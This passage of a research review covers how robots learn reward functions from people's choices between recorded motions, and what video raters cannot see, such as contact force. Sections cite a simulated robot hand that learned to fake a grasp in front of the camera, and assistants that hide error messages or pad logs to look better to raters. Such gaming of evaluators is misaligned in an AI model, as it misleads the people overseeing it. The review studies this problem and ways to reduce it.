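Other live experiments did find that noise mattered. *The Benefits of Sound Resound* (Nwagwu, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) cites one by Trovato and colleagues in which people gave worse ratings when a speaker played a robot's motor sounds. Allen and colleagues describe another in which people had worse impressions of a noisy robot in the room than of the same robot with its noise muffled or either of two silent versions on a screen. Some of the difference between live and video ratings may therefore come from the sound rather than the robot's presence.

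Sound can change how a movement looks. In *Smooth Operator*, Robinson et al. added three artificial soundtracks to a video of a robot and showed each version to a different group. Depending on the sound, viewers rated the same movement as more or less precise, elegant, jerky or uncontrolled. The added sounds also lowered perceived safety, although the subtlest one made no significant difference to any rating. A smoothness rating from a silent clip may therefore not hold when the robot's motors are audible.

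A quieter robot can make some people uneasy. Nwagwu and colleagues had 30 people build a Lego set with their backs to a robot that brought them more bricks. The robot either made only its normal motor noise, chimed on delivery and departure, or played a melody as it drove. Discomfort ratings did not differ significantly, but in nine comments people linked unease to the version without added sound, and one person called it "kind of scary". People found the robot easier to locate with the melody than with the chimes. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people generally located a robot more accurately when it had an added warning sound.

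Someone with her back to a robot relies on its motor noise, but a video viewer always has the robot in view and so may find the noise merely annoying. Even a clip with sound doesn't reproduce the loudness, because viewers set their own volume. Allen and colleagues checked that people could hear test sounds, but couldn't stop them from turning the volume down afterwards.

### Depth, speed and size

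A single camera shows distances across the picture much better than distances along its line of sight. Suppose a camera films a person from 5 metres away. If a robot passes a metre farther to the side, its image shifts by about 11 degrees. If it passes 1.5 metres behind the person instead of half a metre, its image is only about 15 per cent smaller. Shadows and the floor give further clues, but a rater can easily miss this threefold difference in distance from the person.

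Raters don't necessarily choose the camera position that would help them most. All 12 interviewees in the study by Lyu and colleagues preferred the view from the front, but the researchers used an overhead camera to show how near a can came to the table's edge. An overhead view, however, shows hardly anything of a robot's height or of how far a can is above the table.

The size of the screen also matters. A robot 1.2 metres tall that fills the height of a 7-centimetre-high picture, held 40 centimetres from the eyes, takes up as much of the viewer's field of view as a real one almost 7 metres away. Viewers know they are looking at a picture and can allow for this, but they don't experience a robot looming beside them.

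Without a familiar object for scale, speed is ambiguous too. A robot 30 centimetres long moving at half a metre per second and one 1.2 metres long moving at 2 metres per second both cover their own length in 0.6 seconds. If they are filmed to look the same size, they also seem to move equally fast. If the larger robot is a scaled-up copy made of the same materials, it has 64 times the mass and about 1,000 times the kinetic energy of the smaller one. A person or a door in the picture would remove much of the ambiguity.

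No experiment seems to have measured how accurately people judge a robot's absolute speed, size or distance from a recording. The comparison by Woods and colleagues can't show this for speed, because its robot always approached at the same speed. Relative speed is easier to judge. Tashiro and colleagues found that a robot arm tended to seem more rushed when it put down a game piece faster, both in the room and on video. With ten participants and p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, this is only a hint that people get the same impression from video.

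Editing can distort speed further. *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) notes that people often speed up or slow down robot videos, and recommends showing the playback rate on the screen. Viewers can then work out how fast the robot really is, but they still don't see the motion as it would look in the room. Doubling the playback rate doubles the speed, but it also multiplies the acceleration by four and the jerk by eight. Speeding up a video can therefore make a gentle motion look abrupt, while slowing it down can hide jerkiness.

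## What happens to a learned reward when raters cannot see what matters?

When a robot learns a reward function from people's choices between recorded motions, the function may leave out anything the raters can't see. Contact force is the clearest example, because an ordinary video doesn't show it. How much this matters depends on the algorithm that turns the choices into a reward function.

### From choices to a reward function

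The usual method starts by showing a rater two trajectories, A and B, and recording which one she picks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the model of choice behind it. Each trajectory has a reward R, which guides the rater's choice but which the robot doesn't know. She picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. If A is better by 1 point it is 0.73, by 2 points 0.88 and by 3 points 0.95. Under this model people can make mistakes, and are most likely to when the motions are nearly tied. The full version multiplies the difference in reward by β (beta), which is higher for people who choose more reliably. Comparisons alone can't separate β from the scale of R, so it is simplest to set β to 1.

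The next step is to find the R that best fits the recorded choices. In the simpler version, R is a weighted sum of features such as duration and contact force:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

For any set of weights, the formula gives a probability for each choice the raters made. The computer adjusts the weights to make the product of these probabilities as large as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

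A neural network can replace the weighted sum. It takes in the robot's position at each moment, or the frames of a video, and scores each moment. R is the sum of these scores, and the computer adjusts the network's internal numbers as it would the weights. The network can respond to things that no engineer listed as features, but it has far more numbers to fit, and nobody can directly read off how much it penalises a newton of force. It also needs many choices from raters. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that each comparison carries little information, and develops ways for a robot to pick the pairs it can expect to learn most from.

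Finally, the robot trains on R. In reinforcement learning, it tries out motions and gradually shifts towards those that score higher. It can end up with motions that no rater ever saw.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm presses against a person's forearm while it works beside her. She loses 1 point for every second the motion takes and 0.1 for every newton of contact force. Motion A takes 4 seconds and presses with 60 newtons, and motion B takes 6 seconds and presses with 20 newtons. A is worth −10 points to her and B −8, so she picks A with probability 0.12. A rater who watches on video and sees only the durations scores the motions at −4 and −6, so he picks A with probability 0.88.

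One pair isn't enough to fit two weights, so suppose both people also compare B with a motion C, which takes 4 seconds with 20 newtons. C is 2 seconds faster than B at the same force, and both people pick C with probability 0.88, which a penalty of 1 point per second explains. The fit then gives the correct force penalty of 0.1 points per newton if the choices between A and B come from the person at the arm, but a penalty of zero if they come from the video rater.

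Training can make the result worse than anything the raters compared. Suppose the robot can finish one second sooner for every 20 newtons of added force, the same trade-off as between A and B, but needs at least 2 seconds. The best motion for the person at the arm takes 7 seconds with no contact force and is worth −7 points to her. A robot trained on the video rater's choices takes 2 seconds and presses with 100 newtons, which is worth −12 to her. ISO/TS 15066 would allow that force against a hand but not against a face.

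De Heuvel and colleagues trained robots on choices people made in VR and on screens. The robot trained on overhead videos passed closer to people, which may be a mild real example of what happens when raters cannot see what matters.

### Which errors average out?

Adding more raters like the one at the screen would make an engineer more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate. Suppose the penalty for duration is already known to be 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the force penalty is then about 0 ± 0.015 points per newton after 100 comparisons of A and B, and 0 ± 0.0015 after 10,000. Both intervals exclude the right value, which is 0.1.

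Random error, by contrast, need not change which motion scores best. Suppose the person at the arm makes all the choices, but picks at random one time in five because her attention lapses. She now picks A in 20 per cent of comparisons instead of 12, and C in 80 per cent instead of 88. Both fitted penalties fall by 29 per cent, to 0.71 per second and 0.071 per newton. Their ratio stays the same, and so does the best motion. A small sample could still mislead by chance, but more comparisons make that less likely.

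A few better-informed raters don't correct for what the rest can't see. If one rater in five can feel the contact and the others see only the duration, the fitted penalty is about 0.025 per newton, a quarter of the right value. Saving a second still adds more reward than avoiding the extra 20 newtons, so the robot still takes 2 seconds. A filter that drops raters who disagree with the majority, like the one Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used, could remove the better-informed raters altogether.

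People may also want different things. Suppose everyone can feel the contact, but only half of them mind it. The fitted penalty is then 0.05 per newton, so saving one second is worth exactly as much as reducing the force by 20 newtons. Every motion lasting 2 to 7 seconds gets the same score, although half the people want the slowest of these and the other half want the fastest. No single reward function can represent both groups. The choices would be the same if everyone minded the contact but only half could feel it, so the choices alone don't show whether people disagree or some of them are missing information.

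The reward function can also lack something the raters know. Suppose every rater feels the contact and dislikes it, but the engineer includes only duration as a feature, and the raters compare only A and B. Most pick B, which is slower and gentler. The reward function can fit these choices only by giving a point for every extra second, so the robot keeps slowing down even after the contact has disappeared.

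### The hand that seemed to grasp

In a well-known case of a blind spot from 2017, Amodei and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite this as an early example of evaluators misinterpreting what they saw.

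This could happen even with careful evaluators. A single camera shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If evaluators rate both equally, training doesn't favor grasping the object, which is harder to learn. A second camera at the side would have shown the difference, but no camera angle would show how hard a robot presses on someone's arm.

### When raters have to guess

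Lang and colleagues worked out what happens in general when raters see only part of what a system does. Their examples are software assistants, but the mathematics also applies to robots. They assume that the system sees everything, while a rater sees only an observation of each trajectory, such as a video. She forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the observation. She averages the reward over these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, and then chooses according to the formula above, with the average in place of the true reward.

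The main theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. A single rater with fixed values represents all raters. Lang and colleagues leave differences between raters to other work, including papers by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. They acknowledge that people don't choose as the formula describes, but expect the problems with real raters to be at least as bad.

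Under these assumptions, the learned reward measures how good a trajectory looks to the rater. Averaged over everything a robot does,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

Training maximises the apparent reward, so it can produce behaviour that looks better than the best available behaviour but is actually worse. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the best behaviour, this must involve more overestimation of the reward, which they call "deceptive inflation", less underestimation, which they call "overjustification", or both. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

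In the worked example, the label depends on the force the video rater assumes, because he can't see the real one. If he always assumes a gentle 20 newtons, A looks like −6 when it is really −10, and he judges B correctly at −8. A robot that chooses A over B then increases the overestimation from 0 to 4 points. If he always assumes 60 newtons, he judges A correctly, but B looks like −12 when it is really −8. Choosing A over B then removes a 4-point underestimation. In both cases, A is really 2 points worse than B, and the person at the arm gets the same hard contact.

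Overjustification more often means extra work to make a good impression. In one example from Lang and colleagues, a software assistant prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because the user might otherwise think nothing was installed. A robot arm could similarly learn to hold every object up to the camera before putting it down. In another example, an assistant hides error messages. The trained assistant stopped hiding them when the simulated rater was suspicious enough of missing messages, and the threshold matched the theory's prediction. A rater's scepticism can therefore remove the incentive to hide things, but too much of it encourages extra work done only to impress the rater.

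Telling the learning algorithm what raters could see and what they probably assumed about the rest helps only if their choices contain the missing information. Motions A and C both take 4 seconds, so the video rater can't tell them apart. If he thinks they are equally likely, his choices reveal only the average of the two rewards. The true rewards of −10 and −6 average −8, but so do the same values swapped, which would make the harder contact the better one. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for what the choices leave undetermined about the reward, and derive the exact condition under which it vanishes.

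Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on small simulated problems with artificial raters. Ordinary learning did not find the best behaviour in any of the four settings, while a version that took account of the raters' beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes, in a setting where the theory left some ambiguity, to luck. The algorithm was also given the raters' exact beliefs, which it would have to estimate with people. However, they prove that small errors in those estimates do only limited harm when no ambiguity remains.

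*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler precaution, which is to train the reward model only on what the person saw when the person understands everything in the observation at least as well as the model does. Otherwise, the model could link people's choices to data they knew nothing about. For example, if fast motions usually press harder and raters pick the fast ones, a network that also reads the force sensor might learn to reward hard contact. Withholding the sensor readings prevents this mistake, but the robot still doesn't learn how much people mind the contact.

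### What current reward models judge

Two reward models from 2026 judge whether a robot is completing its task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to score videos of a robot's attempts from 1 (no visible change towards the goal) to 5 (perfect completion). The score depends only on the final state, so a robot that sets a cup down gently and one that slams it down beside someone's hand can both score 5.

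To test the larger model, Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model | 10% | 45% |

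With so few trials, chance could explain the differences between RoboReward and the person. The person judged only success or failure, so even the human reward left out how the arm moved.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a reward model partly on comparisons built automatically from more than a million trajectories, without asking people for new choices. They rank a success above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one in which part of the action runs backwards. These preferences concern progress on the task. On one real task, training with this reward raised a robot arm's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent.

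The model compares eight frames from each video, however long the video is. Liang and colleagues fixed the number so that the model couldn't use length as a shortcut for judging quality. But eight evenly spaced frames look much the same whether a motion took four seconds or eight, so the comparison probably misses most differences in speed and jerk. The researchers acknowledge that the model has no direct access to contact forces and that they didn't train it to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

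### Evaluators beside the robot and on the internet

Researchers also use comparisons to rank policies, the programs that decide how a robot moves. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran two policies one after the other on a real arm, without knowing which was which. They chose the task and arranged the scene themselves. After each pair, they scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred and explained why.

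The researchers collected 612 comparisons and fitted one score per policy, using a version of the choice formula that lets tasks differ in difficulty. Evaluators chose their own reasons for preferring a policy. They regularly gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently. An evaluator in the room could also prefer an arm because it was quieter or alarmed her less, but nobody asked her about comfort or perceived safety, so her preference might reflect either, both or neither. The safety checks before a policy joined the pool were meant to protect the robots from damage.

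In *RobotArena ∞*, by Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), crowdworkers watch pairs of videos from simulated versions of real scenes, say which robot performed better overall or that the two tied, and explain their choice in writing. The study collected more than 8,500 comparisons of six policies. Online comparisons are far easier to scale up than laboratory studies, but the crowdworkers can't feel contact or hear the motors, and they aren't near an arm that could hit them.

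Some evaluations ask people about the motion. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), participants watched videos and gave each policy a single score from 1 to 5 for both whether it did the task and how smoothly, stably and well coordinated it moved. A low score therefore doesn't show which of these was poor. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes another evaluation, Eval-Actions, which combines expert grades, preference rankings and calibrated indicators of the motion.

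Measuring motion can reveal differences between policies that success rates miss. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box about equally often, succeeding in 54 and 48 per cent of attempts. One had four times the jerk of the other (27.6 against 6.8 metres per second cubed), and its path was 2.7 times as long. A reward based only on success would score them nearly equally. These measurements don't show whether a person nearby would notice or mind the difference.

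*HABIT* (2026) is a collection of training tasks, such as clearing shelves and serving tables, in which robot arms share a workspace with people. A robot succeeds only if it doesn't collide with the person or touch anything the person is holding. This condition covers an important part of physical safety, but an arm that stops a centimetre from someone's face would still meet it. None of these evaluations includes people's ratings of how safe or comfortable they felt beside the robot.

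### Do automated judges match people?

A vision-language model can also replace the rater. Developers usually check such a model by comparing its scores with people's, but if those people watched videos, a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their errors about whatever the videos didn't show. A model that always agreed with the video rater in the worked example would also pick the harder contact 88 per cent of the time.

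Even by this standard, the results for motion are mixed. *RoboJudge* (2026) tested AI judges on computer-generated videos of robots that people had rated for following the instruction and obeying physics. Scores from the best judge, a model trained for the study, correlated with people's at 0.775 for instructions and 0.645 for physics. Existing judges also had the most trouble with physics. GPT-5.5, for example, missed extra hands that appeared in one video.

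*RoboWorM* (2026) likewise reports that vision-language models struggle with fine details of geometry and movement in such videos. Both studies concern errors in generated footage that a recording of a real robot wouldn't contain, such as objects that change shape. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how well models judge real motion.

*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) found better agreement. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated videos of four-legged robots generated by three versions of a system, and both ranked the versions in the same order for naturalness. The study concludes that Gemini is a reliable proxy for human perception in this setting. But with only three versions, a random ranking would match people's ranking one time in six. Averages over 20 sets of videos also don't show whether Gemini and people agreed about any particular video.

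Averaging can make a judge look very accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), one model predicted a video of a robot's actions and their results, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. Across six policies, the success rates from this method correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. Each rate came from 90 attempts, so errors in both directions could cancel out. Success is also easier to check than the quality of a motion, because it usually leaves a visible result, such as an open drawer.

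*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on questions about 60 real scenes of robots moving among pedestrians. The questions covered where the pedestrians were, how they and the robot moved, and whether they were reacting to each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.0, matched a randomly chosen person's answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for another person and 64 per cent for a simple set of rules. On questions about movement over time, the model's figure was 46 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for another person. Newer models may do better, but no question covered how comfortable the pedestrians were, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can judge that.

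## How can comparisons be collected so that the reward reflects what people feel?

When raters can't see how hard a robot presses, an engineer can measure the force and include it in the reward directly. Raters' comparisons are then needed only for the rest of the reward, such as how much a faster motion is worth. This works for anything a sensor can record, including clearance and noise. But the sensor only measures the force, and someone still has to decide how much is acceptable or how much reward to subtract for each newton.

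### Limits and known terms

A limit is the simpler option. In the example of the arm pressing on a woman's forearm, the robot trained on the video rater's choices took 2 seconds and pressed with 100 newtons, which she valued at −12 points. If the engineer capped the force at 65 newtons, the robot would take 3.75 seconds, and she would value the motion at −10.25. The best motion for her used no contact force and was worth −7. The cap makes the contact gentler, but the robot still presses as hard as the cap allows because the reward doesn't penalize force.

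A penalty for each newton would discourage it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, describe a way to combine such a known term with people's choices:

reward = known part + learned part

The reward can be the sum of a known part and a learned part. The known part can be an engineer's best guess, a formula written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The learned part is a neural network, trained until the sum fits the choices people made in the comparisons.

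A known part of the reward can speed up learning considerably. After 800,000 training steps in simulation, a real arm picked up a cube and brought it to a target in 95 per cent of trials, while an arm trained with PEBBLE, the method that Cao and colleagues extended, never succeeded. On two easier tasks, the final gap was only five percentage points. But a computer generated the choices for these tests from the true task reward, so they had none of the blind spots a person might have.

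If the rater has a blind spot, the learned part can undo a known part that is correct. When the researchers reversed the sign of the known part, so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour, the robot still succeeded 100 per cent of the time because the learned part outweighed it. That is useful if the engineer guessed wrong. But the video rater's choices show no dislike of force, so a learned part trained on them would add back the 0.1 points that the known part subtracts for every newton.

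Withholding the force readings from the learned part doesn't solve this. If the learned part can respond only to duration, the best fit to the video rater's choices is a penalty of about 2.6 points per second instead of 1. Saving a second is then worth more than avoiding 20 newtons, and the robot again presses with 100 newtons. Fitting the learned part alone to the choices and then adding the force penalty is safer. In the example, this gives the right values of 1 point per second and 0.1 per newton. This method assumes that the raters ignored force completely. If they partly guessed it from what they saw, the reward would count some of it twice.

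If the known part of the reward can't be corrected, its mistakes also remain. For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that gave half of the maximum score for standing still. The learned part of the reward had to offset some of that score before the walker could make progress.

Random mistakes in the comparisons do less harm when an engineer specifies the known part of the reward. Cao and colleagues reversed some of the choices in a button-pressing task. With 10 per cent reversed, the success rate was 99 per cent with the engineer's part and 16 per cent without it. With 15 per cent reversed, the rates were 46 and 2 per cent.

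The same paper also reports a test with real people, in which five volunteers answered 400 questions about animations of an arm opening a window. According to the appendix, in comparisons like the one it illustrates, most of them preferred the motion with the lower score under the true task reward, because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect. The appendix doesn't report how many comparisons this covers. It is probably a limited set, since the robot could hardly have learned to open the window from choices that usually favored the lower score.

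The interface showed each motion's score above its animation, so choosing the lower-scoring motion is stronger evidence that a person disliked the other one. But volunteers could also use the score to break ties, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with the score without seeing it. Clumsiness is also visible in an animation, so the result is not evidence about properties that an animation doesn't show.

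### Choosing between motions people have felt

People who have felt a motion can take its force into account without anyone measuring it. Much of the evidence comes from exoskeletons, motorised frames worn to support movement. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers which of two trials they preferred and let them suggest improvements. Walking in an exoskeleton is unfamiliar, and the researchers expected wearers to find comparisons easier than numerical scores. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to six gait features, with six wearers.

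In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), eight people walked on a treadmill wearing an exoskeleton that assisted their hips. For each comparison, they tried two assistance settings for 20 seconds each, with 5 seconds of unassisted walking in between, and said which they preferred. After 12 comparisons, an algorithm had learned a reward function for each wearer.

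People tended to choose settings in which the motors worked with their legs more than against them, although this was not one of the six features in the reward. Each person's joint movements hardly changed between settings, so a video would probably have shown very little of the difference.

The researchers then checked each person's preferred setting by comparing it with altered versions. For four of the eight wearers, the check failed when the alteration was to how quickly the assistance built up. These wearers may not have noticed the change or minded it. The researchers had also kept all the settings gentle enough to be comfortable, so the study can't show how well the method would learn to avoid unpleasant ones.

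*Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020) compared wearers' preferences with those of onlookers. Seven people with a below-knee amputation walked on an artificial foot with adjustable ankle stiffness while prosthetists, the professionals who fit artificial limbs, watched from the side. After each walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they would make the ankle stiffer or softer.

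On average, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 26 per cent stiffer than the wearers did. They were also less consistent. A typical wearer would ask for a softer ankle 84 per cent of the time when it was 5.6 per cent stiffer than she liked, but a typical prosthetist was that consistent only when the ankle was 23 per cent stiffer than the prosthetist's own preference. The prosthetists may have wanted a stiffer ankle for the sake of the wearer's long-term health, so the difference in preference is not necessarily an error. That doesn't explain why their answers varied so much more than the wearers' did, even though they were trained observers in the same room.

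Comparisons take longer to collect when people have to feel the motion than when they watch it on video. Each comparison took wearers at least 45 seconds in the study by Ramella and colleagues, while raters watching plain videos in the study by Lyu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds. People may also want different assistance at each walking speed or with each load, which multiplies the number of settings they have to try.

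*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a person's answers in one condition to help predict their preferences in similar ones, to reduce the number of settings each person has to try. With data from nine healthy adults, trying five settings per walking speed estimated their ankle preferences as well as trying about eight and analysing each speed separately. For elbow support, five settings were as informative as about six.

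The researchers calculated these savings from data they had already collected. They haven't yet shown that sharing answers helps while someone is wearing the device. In simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly from one condition to the next.

### Drivers and passengers

The role in which a person experiences a motion also matters. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and come back later as passengers in simulated self-driving cars. One car copied the participant's own driving, another copied someone else's, a third drove defensively, and a fourth drove aggressively. Participants didn't know that any of the cars was copying them.

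Across four driving tasks, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. In each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which car that was. When a car copied one participant's own driving, the participant said it left more room than they probably would have.

The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in another, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The main analysis also seems to treat answers from the same person as independent. The simulator's seat didn't move, so passengers saw the car brake and turn but didn't feel it move, and they might choose differently in a real car.

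Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a similar result from a survey of 352 people, most of whom wanted a car to drive as they do, but less aggressively. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own style. The survey shows only what people expect to like, and the simulator study suggests they may not know how they drive.

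### Questions people can answer

Even someone who can feel the robot may be unable to choose between two motions that are nearly the same. A robot can avoid wasting their time by estimating how much it would learn from each question. Bıyık uses mutual information as one measure of this: how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward, on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

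Suppose the woman at the arm is equally likely to lose 0.1 points per newton or not to mind force at all. Motion A is 2 seconds faster than B but presses 40 newtons harder. Under the usual choice formula, she picks A with probability 0.12 if she minds force and 0.88 if she doesn't, so her answer provides 0.47 bits of information on average. If the motions differed by only a twentieth as much, the probabilities would be 0.475 and 0.525, and her answer would provide 0.0018 bits. About 260 such answers would provide as much information as one comparison of A and B.

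A question can also be easy to answer but useless for learning whether she minds force. Motions B and C press equally hard but C is faster, so she will usually pick C either way.

This calculation fails if the rater can't perceive the feature the robot is asking about. The formula treats a comparison of A and B as just as informative when the rater is watching a video, so a robot that relied on it would waste questions on forces he can't feel. Engineers therefore have to specify which features raters can perceive and how large a difference must be for raters to notice it.

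Ramella and colleagues ran a pilot study to find settings that wearers could tell apart. *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* measured such a threshold and found that eight wearers of artificial feet could correctly identify a 7.7 per cent change in stiffness 75 per cent of the time. Designers of mobile robots would first have to measure similar thresholds for features such as clearance and jerk. Showing raters the measurements, as Lyu and colleagues did, can make small differences visible, but people can't tell from a number on a chart how the contact would feel.

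People can also say what they want changed. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watch one motion and type a comment such as "move farther from the stove". A comment that names one of three features and the direction of the change is one of six possible messages, so it can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a choice between two motions.

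To use these comments, the researchers first trained a model on pairs of motions, with sentences describing how the motions in each pair differed. The model represents both motions and sentences as lists of numbers. Adding the numbers for a comment to those for a motion gives an imagined motion with the requested change, and the reward function learns to score this motion above the original. It also learns to score it above versions with other changes, since the person could have asked for those changes but didn't.

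Ten people tested the method on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and made 20 pairwise choices. Commenting took 11.3 per cent less time per question than choosing, even though people had to type, because they watched only one motion. They also rated the robot's learning and working with it 23.9 per cent higher on average when they gave comments. Nine people were satisfied with how little time commenting took, compared with one for choosing, but eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for commenting.

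The arm had learned from 321 recorded motions that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, so the training data didn't cover a request such as "press more gently". Yang and colleagues also told participants to keep the robot away from the pan, and nobody touched the arm, so the experiment tested how well people could convey a known goal rather than how they felt beside the robot. Raters who don't notice the force when watching a video also have no reason to mention it in their comments.

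### Demonstrations and corrections

People can say what a robot should change about its motion, but by pushing its arm they can also show how much. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) lets people teach a robot arm in three ways: guiding it through the whole task, pushing it during part of a motion to correct it, or ranking motions it has performed. For each input, the algorithm generates slightly different trajectories and trains a neural network to score the person's own version higher.

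Fifteen people used this combined method and three others, giving each method six inputs. The combined method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while the others received either demonstrations alone or demonstrations and rankings. When five people taught the arm to reach a goal while staying away from the person teaching it, the combined method came closer to the intended motion than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it was significantly better than two of the three alternatives.

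In tests with simulated people, the combined method mainly helped when the robot's list of features was missing some that mattered. When the list already included them, the method did as well as or worse than methods built around those features. This makes it promising for feelings that an engineer didn't anticipate. But the researchers measured success by comparing the robot's motion with the ideal for an assigned task, not by asking people how comfortable they were.

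Pushing a robot is practical with a slow arm but less so with a delivery robot in a corridor. Demonstrations can also mislead, because people may move a robot in ways they wouldn't like if they weren't controlling it, just as people seem to drive in ways they wouldn't like as passengers.

Corrections also depend on what people expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm if it seemed about to make a mistake. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts for half of the people and 75 per cent for the other half.

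| | Less competent arm | More competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People corrected the competent arm more readily than the incompetent one, and earlier in the motion when its path was legible or predictable. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent arm and overlook more of its mistakes. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue from correcting the incompetent arm so often is a less likely explanation, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

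Legible motion did not significantly change how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. The study had only ten people for each combination of the arm's competence and type of motion, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Legibility seemed to affect the corrections themselves. With the less competent arm, greater physical effort was less closely linked to precision when the motion was legible than when it was predictable.

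These results matter for robots that treat the lack of a correction as approval. The rates in the table imply that about 26 per cent of uncorrected attempts were failures with the poor arm, compared with 1 per cent with the good one. As a robot improves, the lack of a correction therefore becomes better evidence that it did the task properly. This conflicts with the study's advice to rely less on such approval when the robot is highly competent. The lack of a correction may still be poor evidence of comfort, since someone who feels uneasy near an arm may prefer not to touch it.

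### Checking video choices in person

An engineer who needs thousands of choices can collect most of them on video and estimate the error in them from a smaller number made in person. Suppose raters compare 2,000 pairs of motions on video and choose the faster motion in 70 per cent of them. The engineer then draws 100 of these pairs at random and has people experience both motions in person. Of these 100 pairs, raters chose the faster motion in 71 on video and 50 in person. The videos therefore overstate how often people prefer the faster motion by about 21 percentage points, and subtracting this from 70 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 49 per cent for all 2,000 pairs.

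The videos help more when fewer answers change between video and live viewing. If the answers for 26 pairs switch from the faster to the slower motion and 5 switch the other way, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 100 live choices alone would give an estimate of 50 per cent with the same margin, so the videos add nothing. If 21 switch to the slower motion and none switch the other way, the margin falls to about 8 points, which would take about 140 live choices without the videos. In the study by de Heuvel and colleagues, about as many answers changed between virtual reality and video as in the first case.

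A small sample is more useful when it targets a suspected blind spot. If video choices have already established the penalty for duration, 20 live comparisons of motions A and B would typically give a force penalty of 0.1 points per newton, give or take about 0.035. That is precise enough to rule out zero, the value the video choices suggest. The engineer should also have people try the trained robot's motions, because it may have learned to move in ways that no rater compared.

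Woods and colleagues compared live answers with answers to videos, as did Hauser and colleagues, but neither team used the difference to correct a learned reward. Shepherd and Rouse collected data close to what such a correction needs, because wearers and the prosthetists watching them judged the same walks. Dividing the stiffness that prosthetists preferred by 1.26 would remove the average difference, but some wearers would still get the wrong stiffness. For two wearers, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 40 to 50 per cent stiffer than the wearer did, so the corrected ankle would still be 11 to 19 per cent too stiff. For two others, the prosthetists roughly agreed with the wearer, so the correction would make the ankle about 20 per cent too soft. Both errors are larger than the 7.7 per cent change that wearers could usually feel.
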